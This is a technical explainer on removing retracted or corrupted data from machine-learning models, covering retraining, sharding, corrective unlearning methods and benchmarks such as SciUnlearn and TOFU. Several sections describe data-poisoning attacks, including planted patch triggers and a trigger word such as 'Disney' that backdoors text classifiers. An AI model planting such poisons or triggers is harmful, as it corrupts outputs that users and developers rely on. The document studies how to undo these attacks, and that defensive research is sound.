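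*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, and training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team had changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the drop doesn't reflect changes in the companies' behaviour alone. A company with a low score may also keep excellent records internally, because the index counts only what companies disclose.

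EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search for these summaries in January 2026. It found four, all from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement was due to start in August 2026, so developers may have published more since that search.

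Even a complete summary would do little to help anyone find a retracted paper. The EU asks for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, and California's similar law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Someone who reads a retraction notice can look the paper up in an open collection like the one Gracia searched, but for most commercial models, only the developer can find out whether the paper was in the training data.

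## Does retraining without the known bad data fix the model?

Once a developer has a list of invalidated records, the most direct repair is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. If the list is complete, this is exact unlearning, because the new model never trained on the bad records and nothing in its weights can come from them.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines removal of a record as exact if every possible model is as likely to result from the procedure as from training without the record. The definition compares probabilities instead of individual models because two training runs on the same data produce different weights, since the program starts from random numbers and shuffles the records.

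### What it costs

Retraining a small model takes little compute. Goel and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on one GeForce graphics card to retrain an image classifier. The accounting fraud detector in the dispute over 17 cases learned from only 28 figures per company-year, so retraining it should also be quick.

Language models are much more expensive to retrain. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took 512 H100 chips three days, or nearly 37,000 chip-hours. The leading commercial models are far larger. The developer also has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing that followed the original training. The Retraction Watch database grows by about 400 papers a month, so the developer would soon have more bad records to remove.

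### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper kind of exact unlearning called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer has to set it up before training the model:

1. Divide the training data into S equal parts, called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
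3. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save a copy of its weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all S models and take a majority vote.
5. To remove a record, find the model that learned from it, go back to the copy saved before the record's slice, and train that model again from there without the record.

With 20 shards, removing one record affects one model and leaves the other 19 alone. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of deletions grows. Suppose the developer deletes K records scattered at random. Each has a 1/S chance of being in a particular shard, so it misses that shard with probability 1 − 1/S. All K records miss the shard with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The shard needs retraining unless they all miss it, and adding up this probability over the S shards gives the expected number to retrain:

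S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

| Records deleted at random | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time at about three deletions per shard (the row for 60 in the table). Adding shards doesn't help much with a large backlog. If the roughly 12,200 retracted papers in the collection Gracia searched were scattered at random over 1,000 shards, the developer would probably have to retrain all 1,000.

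Grouping the data by source can greatly reduce the amount of retraining. Joachim Boldt's 240 retracted papers would almost certainly reach all 20 shards if they were scattered at random, but a developer who had kept each author's papers together would have to retrain only one. This works without knowing in advance which authors are dishonest, because editors who catch an author usually check the rest of that author's work, so discoveries of fraud cluster by author. The grouping is less effective for papers with several authors, and it doesn't capture other people's reviews that relied on the fraudulent results.

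Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea on photographs of house numbers, putting the records whose owners were most likely to request deletion together in a few small shards. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that grouping people who are likely to withdraw their data could make the model less fair to them. A similar problem could arise in science if a developer put all the papers from one field in one shard, because the other 19 models would vote on questions about a field missing from their training data.

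Even with random shards, each model learns from less data. On two simple tasks with 20 shards, SISA was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining after a handful of deletions, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. In a further test, starting each model from one already trained on other photographs recovered most of the accuracy, but SISA cannot remove a bad record from that starting model. Language models need so much text that splitting it 20 ways would probably do even more harm.

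### Restarting from an earlier copy

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If all the bad records entered during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without those records. The result is still exact, because the pretrained model never processed them.

Checkpoints are less useful for records in the pretraining data. The developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the earliest bad record. If a model reads its training data once, in random order, the first of K bad records comes on average 1/(K+1) of the way through. The developer can therefore keep half of the training on average if there is one bad document, but only about 1% if there are a hundred. For a single deletion, SISA's slices save less (a third of the work at most), because the model trains on the earlier slices again each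 time a new one is added.

A developer could improve these odds by training on the riskiest documents last. Recent papers would be an obvious choice, since half of the retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' collection were retracted within 21 months of publication. But the order of the data can affect what a model learns, so the developer would have to test whether the new order makes the model worse.

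Some models can't be retrained from an intermediate point. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a decision tree chooses each split according to the data it has, so new data means rebuilding the tree. The accounting fraud detector uses decision trees, but it is small enough to retrain in full.

### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo allows a developer to remove a whole collection of data without retraining. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several smaller networks, called experts. Developers usually train all the experts together, so one bad document can affect any of them. Shi and colleagues instead trained a base model on public web text, then trained seven experts separately, each on one collection, such as news, academic papers or Reddit posts. They kept the base model's weights fixed while training the experts so that the experts would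 work together.

The developer withdraws a collection by deleting its expert and the matching router entry. No other part of the model has learned from that collection, so the removal is complete. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

However, an expert is a very large unit to remove. A developer who learns that one news story was invented has to give up the whole news collection or retrain the news expert. Retraining it would take 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used to train the base model. A developer could reduce the amount of data to remove or retrain on by training a separate expert on less reliable sources, such as preprints.

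The guarantee also covers documents, not the claims in them. If people discussed the invented story on Reddit, the Reddit expert may have learned it too. Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to separate news from other web text, so any news story it missed would have stayed in the base model's training data.

Separate training also reduces performance. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts and the base model averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data at once averaged 51.5, though it used about twice as much compute.

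### When some of the bad data remains

All these methods remove only the records that the developer has identified. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for requests to delete personal data, where the company knows what to remove. They left out deliberately corrupted data because they considered their guarantee far stricter than that problem required. Goel and colleagues showed that the same guarantee can be too weak for corrupted data.

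They call the problem corrective unlearning. If B is all the bad data and F is the part that the developer has found, the identified fraction is

α = |F| / |B|

where the bars mean the number of records. With α = 1, the developer has found everything and retraining is exact. With α = 0.8, a fifth of the bad data is still there when the model trains again.

The team measured what this does to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, photograph collections with ten and 100 categories. They tested two kinds of corruption. In the patch test, they added a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to 1% of the photographs and gave all of those photographs the same false label. In the label test, they swapped labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the corrupt photographs, and measured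 the repaired model's accuracy on new photographs of the affected kind.

In the patch test, retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found more than 80% of the corrupt photographs. These made up 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 photographs, so finding 80% of them still left 100, or 0.2% of the training data. That seems to be enough to teach a classifier what the patch means, since the results followed the same pattern when the team started with only 100 corrupt photographs.

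In the label test, by contrast, retraining improved the classifier steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels. The correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the swapped ones during training, so removing each wrong label reduces the influence of the rest. No clean photograph contains the patch, so the clean data doesn't counteract what the model learns about it.

These tests make the developer's job easier than it would be in a real case, in two ways. Every photograph on the developer's list is corrupt, whereas a list of retracted papers includes some with sound results. The list is also a random sample of the corrupt data. Real discoveries aren't random, because investigators are more likely to examine famous papers closely than obscure ones, so the known frauds may not resemble the rest. Which records the developer finds can matter more than how many, as in the Delta-Influence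 test, where removing 19% of the corrupt images was enough.

### Shrinking the weights behind the error

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, succeeded where retraining failed. Foster and colleagues developed it in 2023. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad records than for the training data as a whole, without training the model on the remaining data.

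SSD estimates the importance of a weight from the squared slope of the loss, averaged over a set of records. Call a weight's importance I_F for the known bad records and I_S for all the training data. If I_F is more than τ times I_S, where τ is a threshold chosen by the developer, SSD multiplies the weight by

β = min(λ I_S / I_F, 1)

where λ controls how strongly it shrinks the weight. Suppose a weight has an importance of 80 for the bad photographs and 2 for the whole collection, with a threshold of 10 and λ = 1. The ratio is 40, so SSD cuts the weight to 2/80, or 2.5%, of its old value. The bad photographs that nobody has found barely affect this calculation, because they make up a tiny part of the average over the whole collection.

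In the patch test, SSD restored the classifier's accuracy on patched photographs when the developer had found only 10% of them. It took under two minutes, but accuracy on other photographs fell by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100.

In the label test, SSD didn't help. Goel and colleagues compared the importance ratios and found that a few weights in the patched model had ratios of up to about 800, while none in the model with swapped labels reached 200. The link between the patch and its label seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can shrink, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many weights that the model also needs for other things.

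*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the damage with two changes to SSD. It estimated importance from the size of the model's outputs in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so the method is less likely to shrink a useful weight by mistake. It also set the threshold automatically, starting very high and lowering it until the model gave the known bad photographs the false label only a fifth as often as before. It didn't aim for zero because about one in ten of the patched photographs really did belong to the category on that label, and the model would stop giving them the label only if the method broke something else.

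The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 patched photographs. A repair score of 100% means the model does as well on patched photographs as one trained without corrupt data.

| Method | Repair score, averaged over 10% to 100% found | Repair score, all found | Average change in accuracy on other photographs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 |
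| Retraining | 40.7% | 99.99% | +0.04 |
| SSD | 83.4% | 85.9% | −5.7 |
| Potion | 93.7% | 94.5% | −1.4 |

Retraining scores almost 100% in the third column by definition, because the scores compare each model with one retrained without any of the corrupt data. Potion works better than retraining when the list of corrupt data is incomplete, and it scored 68% with a single corrupt photograph to work from. It did less well on harder tasks, such as ImageNet, where its average repair score for the white patch was 71%.

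Newer methods also work with incomplete lists of the bad data. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, reset the weights most closely tied to the known bad data, then train the model on the remaining data, including the bad data that hasn't been identified. This restored high accuracy on patched CIFAR-10 photographs with only 10% of the corrupt ones identified, so training on contaminated data doesn't always bring the error back. On CIFAR-100, an older and slower method did better.

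*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new weights to the network, directs the effect of the corruption into them, and then switches them off. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method for people who don't have the original training data, such as anyone who downloaded a finished model. The method uses a small sample of corrupt records to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the weights, then moves them back.

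### From photographs to fraudulent text

Goel and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. The patch results probably don't apply to most fraudulent papers. The classifier learned the same rule from all 500 patched photographs, so a few of them were enough to locate it in the weights. A fabricated study of green coffee and a forged cheetah fossil share no such rule, so finding where the model stores one gives the developer very little help in finding the other. Schoepf and colleagues excluded swapped labels from their experiments for a similar reason, arguing that mislabelled photographs have nothing in common for a method to remove.

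Papers from the same paper mill may be an exception, since they can share templates and stock phrases. But a method that suppressed their style might not remove their claims from the model.

Because the false claims share no common pattern, a forged fossil claim left in the data won't bring back the green coffee claim once the developer has removed every copy of it. For text, the developer should therefore calculate α separately for each claim, counting the original paper, its copies and the reviews that repeat it.

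A developer can find most of the copies and still not fix the model. In the factory fire example, 35 pages gave the wrong death toll and six gave the right one. Deleting 28 of the wrong pages (α = 0.8) would leave seven wrong pages against six right ones, and the retrained model could easily give the wrong number. Deleting five more would leave only two wrong pages, making the correct answer much more likely. This is closer to the label test, in which every deletion helped a little, than to the patch test.

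Classifiers and language models also differ in what they output after a successful deletion. A classifier retrained without a false label can still label the photograph correctly, because it has learned what a cat looks like from thousands of others. A language model often can't infer a missing fact this way. If the developer deleted all 41 pages about the fire, the model couldn't infer the number of deaths from reports of other fires. It might output "I don't know" or a made-up number. Exact retraining would have removed the false claim in either case, but a true one would have to come from the remaining data. The next section covers whether approximate methods can remove such a claim from a language model with less computation.

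The results apply more directly to accounting fraud detectors, which sort companies into two groups much as a classifier sorts photographs. In the earlier example, investigators had caught two of ten frauds, so α is 0.2. Once investigators expose a fraud, the developer knows the right label and can correct the record instead of deleting it. In a test on medical scans, Goel and colleagues found that pushing the model away from its old answers worked well even when much of the bad data was still unidentified. The scans had only two possible labels, so the opposite of a wrong label had to be right. But a fraud detector is small enough that the developer can simply correct the labels and retrain it whenever investigators expose another fraud.

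## Can unlearning remove a false claim without retraining?

A developer who can't afford to retrain a language model can use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights so that the model stops giving a particular answer. This takes much less computing than retraining. Paul and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 chip, whereas FlexOlmo's base model, which is about the same size as theirs, took nearly 37,000 chip-hours to train. However, it is difficult to find out how much of the claim remains in the model afterwards.

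### Pushing an answer out of the weights

Most of these methods train on questions and answers rather than on the original documents. The forget set holds questions whose answers repeat the false claim, and the retain set holds questions that the model should go on answering as before. If L_F and L_R are the average losses on the two sets, the developer looks for weights w that minimise

−c_F L_F(w) + c_R L_R(w)

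where c_F and c_R set the importance of forgetting and retaining. The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general version of this objective with an optional penalty for moving the weights far from where they started.

Gradient difference follows the objective directly. Each step moves the weights up the slope of one loss and down the slope of the other:

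w′ = w + η c_F ∇L_F(w) − η c_R ∇L_R(w)

Suppose a single weight is 0.50, the step size η is 0.1, c_F = 1 and c_R = 3. The slope is −4 for the forget set and −1 for the retain set, so raising the weight would make both the false claim and the sound answers more probable. The forget term lowers the weight by 0.4 and the retain term raises it by 0.3, so the new weight is 0.40. With c_R = 4, the two terms would cancel and this weight wouldn't change. When a false claim shares more of its weights with sound knowledge, unlearning it is slower or does more damage to that knowledge.

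The forget term also has no natural stopping point. A model can always make an answer less probable, so the loss can rise without limit, and a long run may wreck the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer fades. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the unwanted answer and p is its probability now, the loss for that answer is

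L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(β log(p₀/p))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a setting. Writing r for p/p₀, this equals (2/β) log(1 + r^β), and its slope with respect to log p is

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1 and the slope is 1, the same as in gradient difference with c_F = 1. With β = 0.3, the slope falls to 0.40 once the answer is a hundred times less probable than it was at the start, and to 0.12 once it is ten thousand times less probable. Developers usually add the retain loss here too.

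### A test on claims from retracted papers

Paul and colleagues built the SciUnlearn benchmark, the most direct test of these methods on retracted science. They matched the Retraction Watch database to Dolma, an open text collection used to train the OLMo models, and kept papers retracted after 2024. GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. After screening, 141 claims from 91 papers remained.

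For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, filling in a blank from two options, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The team divided the questions into two sets, trained the model to forget one, and tested it on both. If the model has forgotten the claim itself, it should fail the second set too. The team also tested the model on claims from sound papers that the retracted papers cited, and on background facts from the retracted papers.

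OLMo could answer a benchmark question correctly through general reasoning, so the team compared its loss on benchmark questions with its loss on questions from papers published in 2025, too late to be in Dolma, its public training data. The average loss was 0.24 on the benchmark questions and 3.88 on the newer ones, which suggests that OLMo had learned much of the benchmark material in training. Some of the gap may come from the screening, which favoured questions that OLMo already got right.

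The table gives the percentage of exact answers before and after the team trained each model to forget the first set of questions. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | Claims from cited papers | Background facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
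| OLMo, NPO with retain set | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 92.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama, NPO with retain set | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 80.5 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the trained questions and barely affected its other abilities, but it lowered the score on other questions about the same claims by only six points. OLMo had mostly learned not to give particular answers to particular questions. Its loss also rose by an average of 3.53 on the trained questions, but by only 0.15 on the others.

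NPO on Llama, the apparent exception, cut the score on the other questions from 76.2% to 12.8%, but it also lowered the score on sound claims from cited papers by 17 points and on general knowledge by nearly 14. A developer who used this method to remove a fraudulent trial would have damaged the model's answers about the legitimate trials around it.

OLMo showed a similar trade-off when the team trained it on the second set of questions instead. Gradient difference reduced exact answers on the first set from 87.9% to 54.9%, so the forgetting carried over, but it also reduced exact answers about the cited papers from 87.3% to 68.3%.

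### What the question formats hide

Part of the gap between the two sets of questions may come from how Paul and colleagues wrote them. On a companion set of computer-science papers, gradient difference left OLMo wrong on 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions it had trained on, and on none of the 101 in the other set. In the example they print, one of a claim's two true-or-false questions states the claim correctly and the other misstates it. If all the correct statements are in the first set and all the misstatements are in the second, a model that had simply switched from answering "true" to answering "false" would fail the first set and pass the second.

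The gap is smaller but remains when the true-or-false questions are left out. On the remaining formats, OLMo got 36% of the trained questions wrong and 14% of the other questions. Before any unlearning, it got about 11% of the other questions wrong across all formats. So the main result holds, though six points may not be the right measure of how far the forgetting spread.

The team also wrote 50 open-ended questions about the computer-science claims. OLMo's average loss on the target answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after unlearning, so the effect extends beyond the four fixed formats. This was a small test of one method, and a model can still give the target answer after it becomes less probable.

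Claims from papers with fewer citations tended to be easier to remove, in that training on one set of questions also caused errors on the other. A claim that hundreds of later papers repeat probably leaves traces in many parts of a model, and a short run of unlearning disturbs only some of them. This is a problem for developers because the frauds most worth removing are often the ones that other researchers cited most.

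The experiment covers a handful of methods, all of which change the probability of answers, on models with seven and eight billion parameters. Methods that act on a model's internal representations might do better, and larger models could behave differently.

### Supplying every bad record

In SciUnlearn, the developer has a list of claims and has to hope the forgetting spreads. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested methods given only a fraction α of the corrupt data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) made the task easier by giving eight unlearning methods every corrupt record as the forget set and a fairly large computing budget. None reversed all the attacks.

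The attacks had different aims. One made tiny changes to training images so that a classifier would mislabel one chosen photograph but otherwise work normally. Another lowered accuracy on all inputs. A third targeted language models that classify text as positive or negative, and made them give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word such as "Disney" appeared. The last added faint random noise to some training examples, which did no harm but left a signal the researchers could look for afterwards.

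The researchers can use that signal to test whether unlearning has worked. They know exactly what noise they added to each example, and after successful unlearning it should no longer correlate with the slope of the model's loss on that example. The test needs only one training run, whereas many others need hundreds of extra models for comparison.

The paper offers two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a short run of unlearning doesn't move them back far enough. They also move the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the one clean data would produce. Many methods try to repair the model by training it further on clean data, which pushes the weights in the wrong direction to undo the change.

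These results are compatible with the success of SSD and Potion against the white patch in the last section, because how well unlearning works depends heavily on the kind of corruption. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods on image classifiers and likewise found that their success at removing poison varied greatly with the type of attack. Nobody designed a fabricated trial to manipulate a model, so the first explanation may not apply to it, but it also has no trigger that a method could find and erase.

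### Subtracting the error from the weights

CUTS, the method in *Subtract the Corruption*, turns further training on bad data into a repair. The developer collects a small sample with the same kind of corruption, which need not come from the original training data, and then:

1. Trains the faulty model on the sample, which makes the fault worse.
2. Records how far each weight moved.
3. Moves every weight in the opposite direction, by some multiple of that distance.

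If w is the faulty model and w_bad is the version after the extra training, the repaired weights are

w′ = w − s(w_bad − w)

where s is the multiple. A weight that rises from 0.80 to 0.90 during the bad training would, with s = 1.5, end up at 0.65. For a planted trigger, the developer chooses the smallest s that stops the trigger from working. For wrong labels, CUTS chooses the s that makes the model give similar images the same label most consistently, with a penalty if it stops using some of the labels. Neither choice requires clean data.

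The method worked well on images. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels replaced by random ones, subtraction raised a pretrained classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, close to the 98.5% of a classifier trained without the corrupt images. Moving the weights by the same amount in a random direction had no effect. CUTS also beat Potion on planted triggers, because Potion ruined the classifier when many of the images were corrupt. Networks trained from random weights recovered less.

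Real errors were harder to correct. Clothing1M is a collection of clothing photographs with unknown kinds of labelling mistakes. The researchers imitated these mistakes by randomly labelling 1,000 images, and subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Training the same faulty classifier on those images with their correct labels raised accuracy to 71.6%. Someone who can obtain even a small amount of verified data may do better by training on it.

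CUTS assumes that the corruption, like a skill, has its own direction in the model's weights. Fraudulent papers on unrelated subjects share no such direction. Fine-tuning a model on a sample of these papers would mostly teach it more about their subjects, and subtracting the resulting weight change could remove sound knowledge of those subjects.

An older version of weight subtraction also did poorly on MUSE-News, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget a set of news articles. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for word-for-word memory of the articles rose from 57.9 to 77.4, when it should have fallen to about 20, the score of a model trained without them.

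### Removal with a certificate

All the methods so far are heuristics, which means that someone has to test whether they worked. Certified removal comes with a proof. It requires that, for any set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers and the retrained model is one trained without the forget set. Full definitions also require the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε = 0.1 and δ is close to zero, an outcome that retraining would produce 10% of the time can occur at most about 11% of the time after unlearning. With both numbers at zero, this becomes exact unlearning.

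Developers can meet the definition for simple models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Removing a record shifts that point slightly. One calculated step, using the same Hessian table as the influence function, moves the model close to the new point, and added random noise hides the remaining distance. That distance grows as the developer removes more records, and eventually the proof no longer covers it. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and no practical calculation shows which one retraining would have reached.

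This limits the value of certificates for invalidated data. A logistic regression used to detect accounting fraud could qualify for one, but its owner could retrain it almost as quickly. Like retraining, a certificate also covers only the frauds the developer has found. If the developer has found two of ten, it guarantees a model much like one trained with the other eight still in the data.

### How to measure forgetting

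*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* explains why checking whether a model still gives the old answers can be a misleading test of unlearning. A classifier retrained without any photographs of cats should fail on cats. But one retrained without a few randomly chosen clean photographs should still recognise nearly all of the removed ones, because it learned from plenty of similar images. A low score on the forget set (the data to be removed) therefore indicates success in the first case and damage in the second. For a false claim, the right score depends on how many other documents repeat it.

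Researchers use several other measures, most of which compare the model with one that never trained on the data. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, describe the usual ones for TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors:

- *Forget quality* is the statistical similarity between the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set and that of a model trained only on the retain set.
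- The *truth ratio* compares the probability of altered, wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. A value near 1 means that the model no longer favours the correct one.
- *Privacy leakage* measures how easily an outsider could tell that the forgotten examples had been in the training data.

The last of these relies on a membership test. The simplest version classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. After exact unlearning, the test should do no better than guessing.

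Measuring forget quality requires a comparison model retrained without the data, which is easy to produce when the data are 4,000 questions about invented people. A developer dealing with a real retraction has no such model, because unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining. The membership test can show that a model no longer retains a detectable trace of one document, but fifty others may repeat the retracted finding.

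Gupta and colleagues also found that good scores on plainly worded questions overstate forgetting, because models often produced the same facts in response to reworded questions.

### Facts that come back

Developers keep training models after removing a fact from them, and the extra training can bring the fact back. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on TOFU and on FaithUn, a set of questions about real people that models had learned about in pretraining. FaithUn is closer to the case of a retracted paper.

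Before unlearning, a small Llama model answered 91.9% of the FaithUn target questions correctly. Unlearning with gradient difference reduced this to zero. The team then retrained the model on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on other forgotten questions, whose facts were not in the new training data. In the worst of several training runs, it answered 48.1% of them correctly.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten people brought the score back to 33.3%. This is more worrying for an honest developer, because companies routinely fine-tune models on such instructions.

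In fact, the score of zero was itself a warning. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that had truly lost the facts would have guessed some of the answers correctly. To get every one wrong, it must have been steering away from the right option, and for that it needed some trace of which option was right. (A model that stopped producing usable answers would also score zero, but this one still answered 81% of the questions about people it was supposed to remember.)

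To keep the forgotten answers from returning, the team simulates their return during unlearning. They train a copy of the model on those answers, record how its weights change, and apply the same change to the model they are repairing. They then train that model to suppress the answers even after the change. To protect its other knowledge, they compare it with a reference model that has received the same change, because comparing it with an unchanged one would penalise the model for learning anything new.

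| FaithUn score, Llama | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the forget set | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 48.1 | 33.3 |
| Gradient difference with rehearsal | 0.0 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| NPO with rehearsal | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Rehearsal is the best answer so far to relapse, and it also left the models better at learning new tasks, by 3.5 percentage points on average. It didn't fully prevent relapse for every method. On TOFU, where the score measures overlap with the forgotten answers, a method called RMU went from 14.0 to 88.0 after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, and it still reached 52.3 with rehearsal.

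NPO resisted relapse well even without rehearsal, but accuracy on people the model should have remembered fell from 89.2% to 56.3%. Rehearsal raised it only to 61.4%. As with Llama in the SciUnlearn test, NPO removed the targeted knowledge more thoroughly but also removed much sound knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested for relapse using the forgotten facts and general instructions. They didn't measure whether the forgetting extended to reworded claims, where SciUnlearn found the methods weakest. A defence that withstands further training would be of limited use if unlearning had never removed other wordings of the claim.

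### Steering with smaller models

The newest methods avoid pushing on the large model directly. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use two small helper models, one trained with the unwanted data and one without it. The difference between the helpers shows which words the data made more likely, and the method applies that difference to the large model's output:

adjusted probability ∝ P × (q/p)^s

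P is the large model's probability for the next word, p is the probability from the helper trained with the data, q is the probability from the helper trained without it, and s sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a sentence about a drug can continue with "reduced" or "did not change". The large model gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helper trained with the fraudulent trial gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the clean helper gives 0.3 and 0.7. With s = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.225 and 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.4. Dividing each by their sum gives adjusted probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.86.

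FinCAD, the method for financial backtests, also subtracts one set of scores from another, but it gets both from the same model. Two helpers of a billion weights each, running beside a model of 70 billion, increase the computing by only about 3%. If that is still too much, the developer can train the large model to imitate the adjusted output and then discard the helpers.

The method's results on the TOFU benchmark were nearly perfect. When the researchers sampled answers repeatedly, the version trained into the weights leaked no more than a properly retrained model. The method was less effective at stopping word-for-word recall of news articles, where simpler filters can work better.

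Setting the strength s too high overcorrects the model. Merchant and Levy give the example of a model that should forget the 2008 financial crisis for a backtest. If investors at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an overcorrected model would give a lower estimate, and the backtest would still be wrong. Results were best with s at around 1.5.

A clean helper, a small model that has never trained on the material to be forgotten, is harder to get for retracted science. The researchers could easily arrange one for TOFU because its authors are invented and entered only through fine-tuning. But any ready-made small model may have learned a retracted trial's claim from the same reviews and news stories as the large model. The two helpers would then give the same output about the claim, and the adjustment would have no effect. The developer would have to pretrain a small model on text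 already cleared of the claim, which takes less compute than retraining the large model but needs the same search of the data.

### Forgetting too little or too much

Cong and colleagues argue that unlearning should make a model produce what it would have produced if trained without the data. They say most methods instead train it to refuse, to spread its probability evenly or to avoid certain answers. The model can still paraphrase the unwanted answers if a method suppresses too few, and it loses answers that other evidence supports if the method suppresses too many.

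They quantify the second error. Let ρ be the probability that a properly retrained model would give to the suppressed answers, and c the highest probability the method allows them. If c is smaller than ρ, the method's output must differ from the retrained model's by at least ρ − c. For example, if retraining would leave a 30% chance of the answer and the method caps it at 5%, the two probabilities differ by at least 25 percentage points.

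The researchers' own method trains two helpers. One learns the forget set together with similar sound material, and the other learns only the sound material. Subtracting the first from the model and adding back the second should remove only the effect of the forget set. The results depended heavily on the choice of sound material. In one test, the overall score was 0.59 when the researchers chose the sound examples most similar to the forget set and 0.34 when they chose at random. A developer removing a fraudulent trial would therefore need to gather good trials of the same treatment.

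The method had the best overall score in five of six main TOFU tests. The team also wrote 232 questions, each about both a forgotten author and a retained one. On these, overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.245, compared with 0.310 for the closest competing method. A retrained model scored 0.282, so by the team's own standard the method suppressed the forgotten answers slightly too much.

The argument is a convincing criticism of suppression, but it assumes that the retrained model is right. In the ivermectin example, the retrained model might still be wrong, because the reviews that pooled the withdrawn trial would remain in its training data. The method by Cong and colleagues is designed to preserve whatever support those reviews give to the claim that the drug reduces deaths.

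### A wrong answer is not a rejection

SciUnlearn counts a claim as forgotten when a model stops giving the expected answer. Yet several quite different answers would pass that test, and the most useful one might fail. Consider the question of whether green coffee extract reduces obesity, one of the retracted claims that Thelwall and colleagues put to GPT-4o mini:

| Model's answer | Likely result in a forgetting test | What the reader gets |
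|---|---|---|
| Green coffee extract reduces obesity. | Remembered | A claim that rests on a withdrawn study |
| I don't know. | Forgotten | No information |
| Green coffee extract increases obesity. | Forgotten | A new claim with no evidence behind it |
| A study reported that green coffee extract reduces obesity, but the journal retracted it. | Remembered, if the test counts matching words | The claim and its status |

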